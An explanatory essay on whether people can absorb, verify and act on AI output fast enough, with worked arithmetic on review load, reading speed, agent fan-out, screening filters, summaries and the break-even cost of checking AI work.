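# The human bottleneck: can people absorb, verify and act on AI output fast enough to capture its value?

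## The steps between AI output and value, and the claim that people are too slow

A human bottleneck occurs when the steps people carry out, rather than an AI system's speed or ability, limit the value gained from its output. The idea is common among people who work with coding agents, which are AI systems that write, run and change software with little step-by-step direction. Suppose a software engineer starts four agents at nine in the morning and each needs forty minutes to build a feature, the figures Addy Osmani uses in *Your parallel Agent limit* (2026). By noon the agents have finished sixteen features. If the engineer needs half an hour to check each one properly, reviewing the morning's output takes eight hours, during which the agents can build more features.

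Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, found that by August 2026 interactive agents worked six times as many hours as employees at Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude. They name human attention as the bottleneck. Hochstein (2026) discusses the study's reading times in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*. At 250 words a minute, a person in marketing and communications would need 12 hours to read what their agents write in a week. A person in engineering or research would need 424 hours, far more than the 168 hours in a week. Much of that text is presumably intermediate work that no one would want to read, so the figure is better treated as an upper bound on the reading needed for review than as an estimate of it.

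### The human steps

AI output is anything an AI system produces for use, such as an answer, a report, a code change, a proof, a diagnosis or a list of findings. People may need to take up to six steps to get value from it. For example, the maintainer of a software project may receive pull requests, which are proposed code changes, from AI agents. First, she selects which request to open. Second, she reads the changed lines until she knows what they contain. Third, she verifies the change. Verification means finding out whether an output is correct and fit for its purpose, so she checks whether the code works and whether the project needs it. The fourth step is comprehension, which means understanding the change well enough to explain it, adapt it and build on it. This differs from knowing that the change is correct, because she can see every test pass without knowing why the change works.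 Fifth, she decides whether to merge it. Sixth, she acts, which includes releasing the new version and dealing with whatever it breaks.

Real work is less orderly than this, since people often verify a thing by coming to understand it. *Useful thoughts on attention and information overload from 1971* (Caulfield, 2018) reproduces a similar list by the political scientist Karl Deutsch, which has no separate step for verification. Deutsch's recipient recognises what deserves attention, keeps track of it, interprets it, chooses a response, carries it out and learns from the result. A reviewer who learns from each round may get through the next one faster.

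People can skip several of these steps for simple tasks. Someone who asks a chatbot for a synonym has nothing to select, recognises a good answer on sight and doesn't need to understand where it came from. A film recommendation hardly needs verification, because a bad one only wastes an evening. Proof-checking software such as Lean can do most of the verifying for a formally written proof by mechanically confirming each step, but a person still has to confirm that the formal statement is the one they meant. The stakes matter as much as the type of output. In *Agentic Code Review* (2026), Osmani contrasts a developer whose side project only a dozen people will ever run with a team that maintains a ten-year-old enterprise system. The developer can probably merge code without reading it, but the team would be reckless to do so.

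### When review load exceeds review capacity

Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, a paper on institutions such as patent offices and courts, puts the bottleneck as an inequality. Let V be the number of outputs that need human review in a period, L the reviewer time that each needs at the required depth, and C the reviewer time available in that period at that depth. The product V × L is the review load and C is the review capacity. People can review everything properly only if

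V × L ≤ C

If a reviewer has 360 minutes a day and each item needs 20 minutes, she can review 18 items. If 60 arrive, the load is 1,200 minutes and the coverage ratio, C/(V × L), is 30%. She can either review 18 items in full and leave 42 unreviewed, or spend six minutes on each of the 60.

If the 42 items wait, they do neither harm nor good. After a five-day week the backlog stands at 210 items, nearly twelve days of work. Starting more agents only lengthens the queue, because the throughput of the whole system equals the throughput of the review step, as Osmani explains in *The Orchestration Tax is You*. In *The Final Bottleneck*, Ronacher (2026) reports that the open-source project OpenClaw had more than 2,500 open pull requests in February 2026. At 20 minutes each, those would take one person over 800 hours, and Ronacher observes that on projects in this state many requests go out of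 date before anyone can merge them.

If the 42 items go out unreviewed, any errors in them go out too. Suppose one item in twenty contains an error, which makes three errors a day, and a full review catches 80% of them. A team that could review all 60 items would catch 2.4 errors a day and miss 0.6. A reviewer who checks 18 items at random catches about 0.7 and misses about 2.3. The organisation hears only about the errors that someone catches, so its records look better than before. In Naito's general form, V items with error probability p and detection probability d leave Vp(1 − d) errors undetected, while the institution observes only Vpd.

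Six-minute reviews have drawbacks too. Naito cites evidence from patent examination, where examiners get fewer hours for each application after a promotion. They then search less and grant more, and the patents they grant are less valid on average.

Naito divides the time per item, L, into triage, judgment and response. Triage here means working out what kind of statement an output contains (a fact, an inference, an opinion, a calculation) and so which standard applies to it. Judgment means applying that standard. Response is whatever has to follow, such as a reasoned rejection or a revised treatment plan. A more accurate model may reduce the time judgment takes, but every output that people accept still needs a response.

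Naito, whose main interest is in load that grows faster than capacity, calls the inequality an uncalibrated hypothesis about institutions. It also counts items without considering their value. If the reviewer can tell which 18 of the 60 items matter most, and those 18 hold most of the value, then 30% coverage may lose very little. Hochstein notices a similar gap in the Anthropic study, which never discusses whether keeping the agents busy is important to the business. An overloaded reviewer is therefore evidence that people cannot check everything, but how much value they lose as a result is harder to determine.

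### Other reasons why value falls short

AI can disappoint for reasons that have little to do with reviewers. A rough test of whether review is the bottleneck is to ask whether an organisation would get more value from AI if it had more hours of competent review.

Where adoption is slow, faster review mostly would not help, because the output does not yet exist or does not reach anyone who can use it. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), based on interviews with people at 58 companies that use Claude, reports that the most valuable uses often involved reorganising roles and workplaces. A company does most of that work once, whereas it has to spend time reviewing every new output. Reorganising can also free people to review.

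When computing power or laboratory capacity is short, people wait for machines instead. A chemist with two hundred AI-designed molecules and a laboratory that can test ten a month is limited by the laboratory, however fast she reads. At Anthropic, agents wait for people, though accounts differ on how much. *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026), a Korean summary of the study, states that about 80% of interactive session time is spent waiting for human input. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*, a Fortune news report, attributes 80% of session delays to such waits, which could be a much smaller share of the total time. Neely (2026), in *Human oversight wears out the overseer (Marek Kowalkiewicz)*, adds that measuring idle time by the clock counts a person who goes home for the night as a bottleneck. Under both accounts of the 80% figure, agents wait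 mainly for people, but agents' idle time is a poor measure of lost value.

Human limits are hardest to separate from the AI's own when the AI is wrong too often. Early in 2026 The Decoder reported Anthropic figures on requests that software sends directly to Claude. The model succeeded at roughly 60% of tasks that would take under an hour and about 45% of those over five hours. These figures are now old, but they can illustrate the arithmetic. At 60%, the reviewer's 18 daily reviews yield about 11 usable results. A perfect model would yield 18 from the same hours, so the model's errors are part of the limit and a more accurate model would help. To get more than 18, a better model would also have to shorten the reviews or make some of them unnecessary.

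According to *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화*, engineers at Anthropic delete or revert code written by agents no more often than code written by people. This is some evidence that bad output isn't what limits the value Anthropic gets from AI, but it is weaker than it sounds, because bad code can also stay in place when nobody reads it.

### The claim in four premises

The claim that people are too slow has the following structure:

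1. AI produces more useful output than people can process.
2. Output yields value only after people take it in, check it and act on it.
3. Neither design nor training can make those steps much faster.
4. Machines cannot take those steps over without losing the value.

Therefore human capacity caps the value that people realise from AI.

The conclusion depends on all four premises. If some kinds of output yield value with no human step, the cap does not apply to them. Premise 3 is a matter of degree. A tool that halves review time takes the reviewer from 18 items to 36, a large gain but still well short of 60. To review all 60 as thoroughly as before, she would need to do 20 minutes' work in six minutes.

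Premise 4 treats two different worries as one. The first is that machines check badly, which better machines could fix. The second is that part of the value comes from a person understanding the result or taking responsibility for it, which better machine checking would not provide. Someone could easily find the second worry persuasive in medicine but not in software testing.

Parts of the argument are much older than current AI. In a 1971 talk, the economist and computer scientist Herbert Simon argued that information consumes its recipients' attention, so that "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention" and most of the burden of information falls on whoever receives it. Caulfield quotes Simon's example of a foreign office whose teletypes fell behind whenever a lot was happening in the world. The office replaced them with much faster line printers, and apparently no one asked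 whether the people reading the dispatches, including the Foreign Minister, could process the larger volume. This is an early version of premise 1. But Simon blamed bad design and held that an information system reduces the demands on people's attention only if it takes in more information than it puts out, so on premise 3 he agrees with the claim's opponents.

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge raised a related worry about industrial control rooms and flight decks in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). She observed that when designers automate everything they can, the operator is left to do the remaining tasks and monitor the automated ones. People are bad at sustaining attention to catch rare errors. Bainbridge cites experiments in which even highly motivated people could not effectively watch a display where very little happened for more than about half an hour. An operator also cannot check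 a computer's decisions in real time if it decides faster and weighs more factors than she does. She can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable, which Bainbridge calls "an impossible task".

A person who reviews sixty mostly correct outputs a day has too much to read, like Simon's minister, and sees too few errors to stay alert, like Bainbridge's operator.

Among present-day writers, the Oxford economist Carl Benedikt Frey makes the claim most directly. In Social Europe's *AI Productivity Growth Won't Match the Computer Revolution* (2026), he describes a "verification tax" on AI output and argues that organisations cannot absorb endless verification. Christian Catalini, Xiang Hui and Jane Wu, whose economic model Murray summarises in *Seeing real value from AI*, argue that scarce human verification will limit how much of AI's benefit the economy can realise. Ronacher expects to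 remain the bottleneck as long as he is accountable for what he ships. In *When AI writes the code, who reviews it?*, Boonstra (2026) reports from Google Cloud that the constraint on shipping software has moved from writing code to reviewing and integrating it. In *Embracing the parallel coding agent lifestyle*, Willison (2025) calls the speed of his own review the natural bottleneck, but he started running several agents at once anyway.

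The dissenters dispute different premises. The software company StrongDM rejects the need for people to check code at all. *How StrongDM's AI team build serious software* (Willison, 2026) describes its system, in which agents write and test code and "converge without human review". Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, agree that human oversight of agents is failing, but they blame the way developers now build and deploy agents and propose designs that would support the overseer. Osmani takes an intermediate position in *Agentic Code Review*. He estimates that AI coding produces about four times as much code but only a tenth more delivered value, and he treats the review work in that gap as the best place to look for improvement. Naito objects to handing the checking to another AI because a fallible verifier must itself be verified, but exempts fields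 where a mechanical check can establish correctness.

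## Attention: how much output one person can take in

Selecting and reading an AI output takes a minimum amount of time, even when the output is flawless. Brysbaert (2019), in *How many words do we read per minute?*, pooled 190 studies with 18,573 participants and found that adults read English non-fiction silently at an average of 238 words a minute. At that speed, a 10,000-word report takes 42 minutes. Most adults read 175 to 300 words a minute, so the same report takes them 33 to 57 minutes. Older people and people who read English as a second language are slower.

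People have little room to read faster. Brysbaert quotes a rough estimate that the eye takes in about seven letters at each stop and makes about four stops a second, which works out to 280 words a minute. An earlier review of speed-reading research concluded that nobody can read more than 1,000 words a minute without a severe loss of understanding. Listening is no faster, since the fastest speech people can follow runs at about the same rate as normal reading. Brysbaert also found no evidence that readers have different "gears" for different purposes, except when they scan a text for particular words. Someone who gets through a 10,000-word report in ten minutes has almost certainly scanned most of it.

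A single coding agent writes six to nine times faster than an average adult reads. *ParallelPilot* (Long, Shi and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft Research paper on developers who run several coding agents at once, cites measured speeds of 34 to 47 tokens a second for coding agents. A token is about three quarters of a word, so an average adult reads about 5.3 tokens a second. The paper also cites an Anthropic figure of roughly 3,200 words of output for each user request, which would take 13 minutes to read.

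These ratios, like the 424 hours of weekly reading at Anthropic, include text that nobody needs to read. For the rest, reading speed gives only a minimum time, because a person checking a contract or a proof presumably reads much more slowly than 238 words a minute.

### The estimate of 10 bits a second

Zheng and Meister (2024) estimate a more general limit in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, of about 10 bits a second for almost every kind of human behaviour. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. The estimate comes from a century of existing studies, according to Caltech Magazine's *The Remarkably Slow Speed of Thought*.

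Zheng and Meister illustrate their method with a fast typist who types 120 words a minute, or two words a second, at five characters a word. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, so she produces 2 × 5 × 1 = 10 bits a second. To check that slow fingers don't explain the low rate, they also look at tasks that depend on perception. A champion who solves a Rubik's cube blindfolded first inspects it for about 5.5 seconds. The cube has about 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements, so he takes in 65 bits, or 11.8 a second. Record holders who memorise a shuffled deck of cards take in about 18 bits a second, and those who memorise strings of ones and zeros take in about 5.

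Their own table lists some faster activities, including speech at 39 bits a second, reading at 28 to 45 and recognising objects at 30 to 50. By the calculation used for the typist, Brysbaert's average reader takes in about 20 bits a second. Ordinary reading speed is therefore a more accurate guide than 10 bits a second to how much AI text a person can absorb.

Several people object that the estimate is incomplete. In The New York Times (2024), the neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei points to the unconscious signals that let people stand, walk and recover from a stumble, which would raise the total enormously. Paradromics, which develops brain implants and so has a commercial interest in the answer, calculates about 465 bits a second for body movement alone. Neither objection applies to reading reports, and Sauerbrei accepts the estimate for conscious tasks.

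Jiang (2026) raises a more important objection in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, arguing that the estimate counts only high-level choices and that a few words can call up a large body of knowledge that speaker and listener already share. A colleague who remembers March learns more from "It's the same bug as in March" than a newcomer would from a page of explanation. A well-prepared person can therefore learn a lot from a short message, even at a low rate in bits.

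The estimate is also of little use for predicting how long a review takes. A decision to approve or reject carries at most one bit, so at 10 bits a second a person could issue 600 decisions a minute. Nobody can review at that pace, because reviewers spend their time finding out which answer is right, whereas the typist doesn't have to judge whether the manuscript is true.

Zheng and Meister also observe that people do one thing at a time, which is more relevant to supervising agents. If a person could pursue a thousand lines of thought at once, 10 bits a second for each would be plenty. In Scientific American's *The Unbelievable Slowness of Thinking*, Meister calls people's inability to do this a deep mystery.

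### Keeping several tasks in mind

Someone who supervises several agents has to remember what each one is doing. *Artificial Stupidity* cites the psychologist George Miller's estimate that working memory, which holds what a person is currently thinking about, has room for seven items, plus or minus two. Later estimates are closer to four. An item can be larger if the person knows the subject well, so an expert may remember "the login rewrite" as one item where a new colleague would need five.

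This limit makes it unlikely that anyone can keep the state of ten agents in her head, but she can still supervise ten by writing things down. The 14 developers Long and colleagues interviewed kept logs, built their own dashboards and spread windows over several monitors. They still missed agents that had stalled, lost track of which session was working on which feature and struggled to resume work after an interruption.

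Switching between tasks also uses up attention. In *The Human Is the New Bottleneck*, Danjou describes running a company with five to twenty agents at once and cites two findings about interrupted work. Sophie Leroy found that part of a person's attention stays on the previous task after a switch. Gloria Mark found that people take more than twenty minutes to return fully to a task after an interruption, though they typically work on two other tasks in the meantime, so not all of that time is lost. Neither finding concerns AI agents, and a developer who expects a question from an agent may recover faster than an office worker whose phone rings.

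### How many agents one person can supervise

Roboticists met this problem two decades ago, when they wanted one operator to control several robots. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, define fan-out as the number of robots that one person can operate effectively at once. Let N be the time a robot works acceptably while its operator ignores it, and I the time it then needs from her. Each robot takes up a share I/(N + I) of her time, and fan-out is the inverse of that share:

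fan-out = (N + I) / I

Suppose a coding agent works alone for 30 minutes and then needs 6 minutes of a developer's attention. Fan-out is (30 + 6)/6 = 6. While the developer attends to one agent, the other five keep working, and she returns to the first just as it finishes its next 30 minutes of work.

Now suppose that a better agent works alone for 120 minutes but produces so much that she needs 40 minutes to review it. Fan-out falls to (120 + 40)/40 = 4, because the review is nearly seven times as long while the run is only four times as long. To keep six agents busy, she would have to finish each review in 24 minutes. Longer runs raise fan-out only if the time an agent works alone grows by a larger factor than the time it needs from a person.

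Olsen and Goodrich give a similar example. If an operator instructed a robot in formal logic, it might then work alone for a long time, but writing the instructions could take so much effort that she would be worse off.

A high fan-out isn't always good, either. Olsen and Goodrich point out that a designer can raise the time a robot works alone by slowing it down. If the first agent took 60 minutes over the same job, fan-out would rise from 6 to 11, but the developer would still get through ten results an hour, because each one still needs 6 minutes of her time. Each two-hour run takes as much of her time as nearly seven short ones, so it is worthwhile only if its output is worth at least as much as theirs combined.

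Perkins, Johnson and colleagues (2025), in *Fan-Out Revisited*, tested the two most common fan-out models and found that both overestimate how many robots a person can manage in practice. They argue that the time a robot works alone combines how long it can cope by itself with how long the operator believes it can. A developer who doesn't trust her agent may check on it after 12 minutes when it could have run for 30, which by the simple formula cuts her fan-out from 6 to 3. If she trusts it too much, she leaves it stalled or heading in the wrong direction.

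Switching between agents lowers fan-out further because she has to remember what each one was doing. If that takes her two extra minutes, fan-out in the first case falls from 6 to 4.75, and she has more to recall with each agent she adds. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) cites several studies in which oversight got worse when one operator had to monitor multiple agents, vehicles or robots under time pressure or in cluttered conditions.

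The number of agents developers report running is in the range these calculations suggest. Most of the 14 developers in the Microsoft study ran two to four at once, and eight usually ran three. Each developer's maximum was generally between three and eight, though one had sent small, separate issues to 20 cloud sessions. Long's team recruited colleagues who already had extensive experience of running more than two agents at once, so typical developers probably run fewer.

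Danjou copes with about six agents on a good day and is overwhelmed with fifteen. Those agents finish in a couple of minutes, so by the formula Danjou has 24 seconds for each decision if six are to stay busy, and about nine seconds if fifteen are. This may help explain why Danjou admits to approving sales emails without really reading them. Danjou can start a long mechanical job and leave it for hours, but design work needs a decision every few minutes.

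### How far a filter can stretch careful checking

So far the supervisor has given some attention to every result. Often she can't, and has to choose. Screening means taking a cheap, fallible first look that decides which outputs get careful verification. You (2026), in *Epistemic Throughput*, works out how much screening can help. The setting is a large set of records, such as papers, bug reports or claims, of which only a few would tell the reader anything useful. The main result is

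gain ≈ I_ver · B · (p + c·√(JK/B))

The gain is the reduction, in bits, in the reader's uncertainty about whatever she wants to know. The other symbols are:

- K, the number of records that she or a machine screens.
- B, the number that she then verifies carefully.
- p, the share of all records that are useful.
- J, the quality of the screening: how many bits the first look gives about whether a record is useful. A worthless filter has J = 0.
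- I_ver, the number of bits she learns by verifying one useful record.
- c, a constant no greater than √(ln 2/2), or about 0.59.

The expression in brackets is the hit rate, the share of verified records that are useful. If she picks records at random, the hit rate is p. The second term is the most that screening can add to that rate. It grows with K/B because a larger pool lets her be more selective about which records she verifies.

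Suppose a reader can verify 20 of 2,000 records, and 1% of the 2,000 are useful. Her filter is very weak. Its quality is 0.001 bits, so it removes little more than 1% of her uncertainty about whether any given record is useful. If she chose at random, she would find 20 × 0.01 = 0.2 useful records on average. With the filter, JK/B is 0.001 × 2,000/20 = 0.1, and 0.59 × √0.1 is about 0.19. Her hit rate is then at most about 0.01 + 0.19 = 0.20, or about 4 useful records among the 20.

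The figure of 4 useful records, twenty times what blind choice would find, is only a loose upper bound. A direct calculation from the definition of mutual information, which J measures, shows that a filter this weak could find at most about 1.3. The result also depends on how the filter's scores are distributed. If they follow a bell curve, You's formula for weak filters gives about 0.4, only twice as many as blind choice.

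The shape of the score distribution matters because the reader verifies only the highest-scoring records. In a bell curve, the top scores are not far above the rest, and a larger pool hardly raises them. Screening 20,000 records instead of 2,000 would increase the expected number of useful finds from about 0.40 to about 0.45. A larger pool helps much more when a few records score far above all the others. In a Pareto distribution with exponent 4, for example, the same tenfold increase would raise the filter's contribution by nearly 80%. You suggests that if doubling the pool does not noticeably improve the best few candidates, more screening is probably not worth it.

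The mathematics generously assumes that records are independent, that every verification uses the same amount of the budget, and that nobody tries to fool the filter. The paper acknowledges that producers can write records whose surface features mimic truth. A fluent AI system may do this without anyone intending it, because its wrong answers tend to read as well as its right ones. This lowers J for any filter that relies on how a text reads.

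The formula also assumes that screening takes little time. If a person spends ten seconds screening each record, 2,000 records take more than five and a half hours. In that case, the filter saves attention only if a machine applies it instead or the records come with a simple signal that a person can read at a glance.

### Summaries as compression

A summary is the most familiar way to save reading time. A 500-word summary of a 10,000-word report takes about two minutes to read. If the reader then reads the full text of one report in four, she spends an average of less than 13 minutes per report instead of 42. The summary easily meets Simon's requirement that an information system should put out less than it takes in.

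Whether she loses anything depends on which reports she opens. In You's terms, a summary is a screening signal, useful to the extent that it distinguishes the reports that need her attention from those that don't. If a summary sounds equally confident whether the report is sound or flawed, its J is close to zero, and she could choose about as well by tossing a coin. AI summaries seem especially prone to this when the same model writes both texts, because a model that misread a source while writing the report may well repeat the mistake in the summary. Caveats are also easy to cut from a short text, and a summary without them overstates the findings.

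How much a summary can safely leave out also depends on what the reader already knows, so Jiang's point about shared knowledge applies here. The person who designed a payment system may need only a sentence to see that a change to it is dangerous, while a newcomer could read the same sentence and miss the danger. Summaries are therefore most likely to mislead people who are new to a subject, who also need them most.

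In a small experiment by Long and colleagues, sixteen developers supervised AI agents on matched sets of short coding tasks, with and without a tool that helped them plan the work, logged what each agent did and summarised progress on a dashboard. With the tool, they completed tasks at a 63% higher rate and supervised about one more agent at peak. They also reported that keeping track took less effort and that they switched contexts less. But they didn't feel significantly more in control or more successful at redirecting agents that had gone wrong.

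The study was small, the tasks were short, and Microsoft sells coding agents, so the 63% may not carry over to a normal working week. The difference between the two kinds of result is more informative. A developer can learn from a summary that an agent has finished or is stuck, but she usually has to look at the code to judge whether it is any good. Long and colleagues recommend giving developers a quick way to get from the overview to the underlying evidence.

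### Overload at work

Field evidence on overload is plentiful but weaker than the laboratory work, and much of it comes from organisations with something to sell. *'Like drinking from a firehose'* comes instead from Tate and Yang, two researchers at Victoria University of Wellington who held a panel discussion with people from industry. They describe "creators" who can produce a plausible 50-page report with AI in 15 to 30 minutes and send it to an expert, who needs hours to correct it. Reading the report once would take nearly an hour and a half at 400 words a page. Some reviewers cope by letting work through. Tate and Yang also report burnout and high turnover among experts in the organisations they spoke with, though they don't say how many organisations or people that was.

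They estimate that creators used to do about 80% of the work on a document and reviewers 20%, and that the proportions have now reversed. Reviewers' share could have quadrupled without their spending any more time on each document. If a document once took eight hours to write and two to review, and AI cuts the writing to half an hour, the reviewer does 80% of the work in the same two hours as before. In that case, the number of documents overloads her, and an organisation could limit that number.

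The best-known survey is about "workslop", AI-generated material that looks finished but that the recipient has to repair or decipher. BetterUp, which sells coaching to employers, surveyed 1,150 full-time US desk workers with Stanford University's Social Media Lab in August and September 2025. According to Fortune (2025), 40% had received workslop in the previous month. Just under half of it passed between colleagues at the same level. Some respondents had received it from people who report to them (18%) or from managers or others above them (16%). Recipients spent just under two hours dealing with each piece.

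The accountancy publication AB magazine reports that the two hours were only about 20 minutes more than recipients would have spent if the sender hadn't used AI. It also gives a cost of $186 per employee per month, or more than $9 million a year for a company of 10,000 people. Those two figures are consistent only if the $186 applies to the roughly 40% of employees who receive workslop. Fortune reports that the cost was based on the time recipients spent. If that means the full two hours, the extra cost caused by AI is only about a sixth of the $186, or roughly $31 a month for each recipient.

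If a sender saves an hour and a colleague spends 20 minutes dealing with the result, the company still gains 40 minutes. But the exchange is bad for the company if that colleague is the one expert whose time is already short. The survey also relies on recipients to judge what counts as workslop and to recall how long it took them. People who resent the work they were sent may well overestimate both the amount of workslop and the time they spent on it.

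An international study cited in *ה-AI חסך לכם זמן?* (2026), from the Israeli news site Walla, found that about 66% of workers had spent extra time checking colleagues' faulty AI output. The BetterUp survey's 40% covers only one month, so the higher figure isn't evidence that the problem has grown. Checking is a burden partly because it has no clear stopping point. The cognitive engineer Karen Feigh notes in *AI Is Still So Riddled With Errors* (Wilkins, 2026) that a checker doesn't know whether an error exists, where it might be or what it would look like.

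Evidence that supervising AI is mentally tiring, as opposed to time-consuming, is mostly anecdotal. Danjou blames exhaustion on the switching rather than the work. One developer in the Microsoft interviews runs five or six agents at a time and now answers their questions during what used to be idle moments while code compiled, which may have been useful rest.

*Beyond Productivity* (2026) studied developers' everyday work. Of the behavioural factors it examined, task type was most strongly associated with how mentally demanding developers found their work, even after allowing for AI use, task length and differences between individuals. Development work was the most demanding, followed by work with other people. If agents take over the routine tasks and leave people with a full day of difficult decisions, the day could become more tiring without getting longer.

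## Verification: when checking costs less than doing the work

A person who has chosen and read an output still doesn't know whether it is right. Checking it can take anywhere from a fraction of a second to several years, depending mainly on the kind of output.

### Four ways to check an output

Machines can check some outputs without human help. If a coding agent writes a function that sorts lists, a test program can run it on ten thousand lists in about a second and report any that come out in the wrong order. A proof checker similarly checks the steps of a formal proof. These checks take almost no effort to repeat, but they cover only what somebody thought to specify, so a test of the sorting function can't show whether the project needed a sorting function.

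People can check some outputs in seconds by looking at them. Someone who asks for a picture of a dog in a raincoat can see at once whether she got one. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, point out that the first AI products to spread widely produced chat, images and short pieces of code, which people can check this quickly.

Checking a draft contract or a diagnosis takes expert judgement. A lawyer may spend an hour checking the contract, and another lawyer may still disagree with her. In *GDPval*, OpenAI's test of AI on professional tasks, experts compared finished pieces of work without knowing which ones an AI had made, and they agreed with each other only 71% of the time (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025).

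People can verify some AI outputs only by waiting for results. If an AI recommends investing in a young company, the investor may not learn for seven years whether the advice was good. An expert can criticise the reasoning sooner, but that won't settle the question.

Many outputs need more than one kind of check. After a change to a payment system, automated tests can confirm within seconds that the sums are right. An engineer may need an hour to judge the design, and only months of real use will show how well it works for customers. Outputs can also become easier to check, as when the engineer writes an automated test for something she used to inspect by eye.

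### When checking is easier than producing, and when it isn't

Checking an answer is usually easier than producing it when producing it involves a search. Finding two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,051 takes some trial and error, but anyone can confirm that 83 × 97 works. Many office tasks are similar. An analyst might read a fund's prospectus for half an hour to find its management fee. If an AI gives her the fee and the page number, she can confirm it in seconds. In *The Checking Problem*, a small study of document work in finance, Ahuja (2026) concludes that tools for extracting such details are worth using even if people review everything.

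This advantage can disappear when the checker lacks the producer's context. *A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching* (2026) argues that reviewing someone else's 200-line script takes more focused effort than writing it, because the reviewer must reconstruct the author's logic before judging it. That is probably too strong for a reviewer who knows the project well, but the problem is real. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation* (2026) lists the steps in checking a scientific paper: identifying the main claims, finding the evidence for each, working out the assumptions, including unstated ones, and judging whether the evidence supports the claims and the methods suit the question. A human author does most of this while writing, but a person who asks an AI to write the paper has to do it afterward, like any other reader.

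Omissions are even harder to check for. If an AI lists eight risks in a contract, a lawyer can compare each one with the text in a few minutes. But to find out whether the AI missed a ninth, she has to read the whole contract with every possible risk in mind, which is the work she wanted the AI to do.

Checking AI output also lacks a clear stopping point, Karen Feigh writes in *Catching AI’s mistakes is a mental burden — and a drag on productivity* (2026), republished by the Kansas Press Association, whereas people generally know when a draft they are writing is good enough. A checker who finds an error has to correct it and then check the correction. Feigh cites research in which people were less likely to fix a mistake they had identified if the fix took more work. She calls the time and mental effort involved the "verification burden" and attributes it to an awkward division of roles,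 in which the machine makes many of the decisions while the person remains responsible for the result.

The length of an output is a poor guide to how much work it takes to check. *Managing Verification Debt* (Celik and Al-Hashimi, 2026) notes that a brief answer can contain an assumption that takes days to investigate, while a long summary of familiar material may be easy to assess. The work also depends on the checker's expertise, since a claim that an expert can judge in minutes may take a novice days.

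### The break-even rule for one task

Whether AI saves time on a task depends on four things: how long it takes to ask, how long it takes to check, how often the output fails and how long it takes to redo. The person spends the asking and checking time on every task, and the redoing time only when the output fails. On average, then, AI saves time if

asking + checking + (failure rate × redoing) < doing it yourself

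Suppose an analyst can write a short report in 60 minutes. Asking an AI for it takes her 5 minutes, and checking it takes 20. Three in ten of the AI's reports are so bad that she rewrites them from scratch. Her average is 5 + 20 + 0.3 × 60 = 43 minutes, so she saves 17 minutes per report. If checking took 40 minutes, her average would be 63 minutes, and writing the report herself would be faster.

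When redoing takes as long as doing the task in the first place, the rule becomes simpler:

asking + checking < success rate × doing it yourself

With a success rate of 70%, the analyst can afford to spend up to 42 minutes on asking and checking.

An analyst deciding whether to use AI has to compare the cost of checking its output with the cost of doing the work herself. The cost of generating the output hardly matters. In *VEX-Bench* (2026), a study of AI-written misinformation, some models produced an article for about 0.1 cents, while fact-checking it with an AI agent cost more than 20 cents. This gap helps explain why unchecked material piles up, but it doesn't make AI a poor choice for the analyst.

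Patwardhan's team applied this rule to 220 of the *GDPval* tasks. Experts needed an average of 404 minutes to do a task and 109 minutes to review an AI's attempt. GPT-5 produced its attempts 90 times faster than the experts. But if an expert reviewed each attempt and redid the task whenever GPT-5's work was not better than a human's, she finished only 1.12 times faster than without AI. By the simpler form of the rule, a model had to succeed in about 28% of tasks to save any time. GPT-5 succeeded in 39%, while the older GPT-4o succeeded in only 12.5% and made experts slower.

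These models date from 2025 or earlier, and the method is strict. When other experts re-examined the attempts GPT-5 had lost on, they most often judged the work usable but weaker than the human version. A current model would presumably do much better, but *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) shows how little that can help if review time stays the same. Even if every attempt succeeded, the expert would still spend 109 minutes reviewing, and with GPT-5's generation time she could work at most 3.6 times faster than before. A larger speedup would require reviewers to work faster or skip part of the review.

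Skipping review is safe only if something shows the reviewer where errors are likely. Ahuja ran six document tasks on four AI models and calculated how much a person would have to review to keep errors below 1%. When the AI gave only answers, the reviewer had to check all of them. When it also cited its sources and stated its confidence, the reviewer could skip about half, and errors stayed below 1% in 17 of 20 cases. But for summaries of long documents, the AI's confidence was almost useless for telling correct statements from errors. Most of the study's documents were also synthetic and tidier than real ones.

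Timed experiments give mixed results. In early 2025, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, randomly allowed or forbade AI on 246 tasks by 16 experienced software developers. The developers took 19% longer with AI. Lijo reanalysed the data and found that AI could have helped on anywhere between 3% and 82% of the tasks. The range is wide because developers did each task only once, either with AI or without it. In a follow-up late that year, nine returning developers took 18% less time with AI, though METR warns that the choice of tasks and participants may have affected that result. AI probably saved time on more tasks by then, but we can't tell from either figure how much of the difference was due to checking.

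### Errors that slip through

Suppose the analyst's check catches nine in ten bad reports, rather than all of them as assumed so far. Of every 100 reports, she now rewrites 27 and sends out 3 that are wrong. Her average time falls slightly, to 5 + 20 + 0.27 × 60 = 41.2 minutes, because she no longer rewrites the ones she missed. She saves 18.8 minutes a report, or 1,880 minutes over 100 reports. If her own reports never contained such errors, AI is worth using only if each of the three takes less than about 627 minutes, or ten and a half hours, to put right.

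Lijo defines the break-even defect cost as the amount of work an extra wrong answer can cause before it cancels out the time AI saves, and calculates it for a well-known experiment with management consultants. The experimenters deliberately chose a task that GPT-4 handled badly. Consultants without AI took 37.7 minutes on average, and 84.5% of them were right. Those with GPT-4 and some training in prompting took 26.2 minutes, but only 60% were right. Using GPT-4 therefore saved 11.5 minutes per consultant but added about 25 wrong answers per hundred, so it saved time overall only if catching and undoing each extra wrong answer took less than about 47 minutes.

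The person who saves the time often isn't the one who pays for the error. Say a wrong report costs the analyst's employer 600 minutes. The three ways of working then compare as follows:

| Way of working | Analyst's time per report | Total cost per report, including errors |
|---|---|---|
| Writes it herself | 60 minutes | 60 minutes |
| Uses AI and checks | 41 minutes | 59 minutes |
| Uses AI without checking | 5 minutes | 185 minutes |

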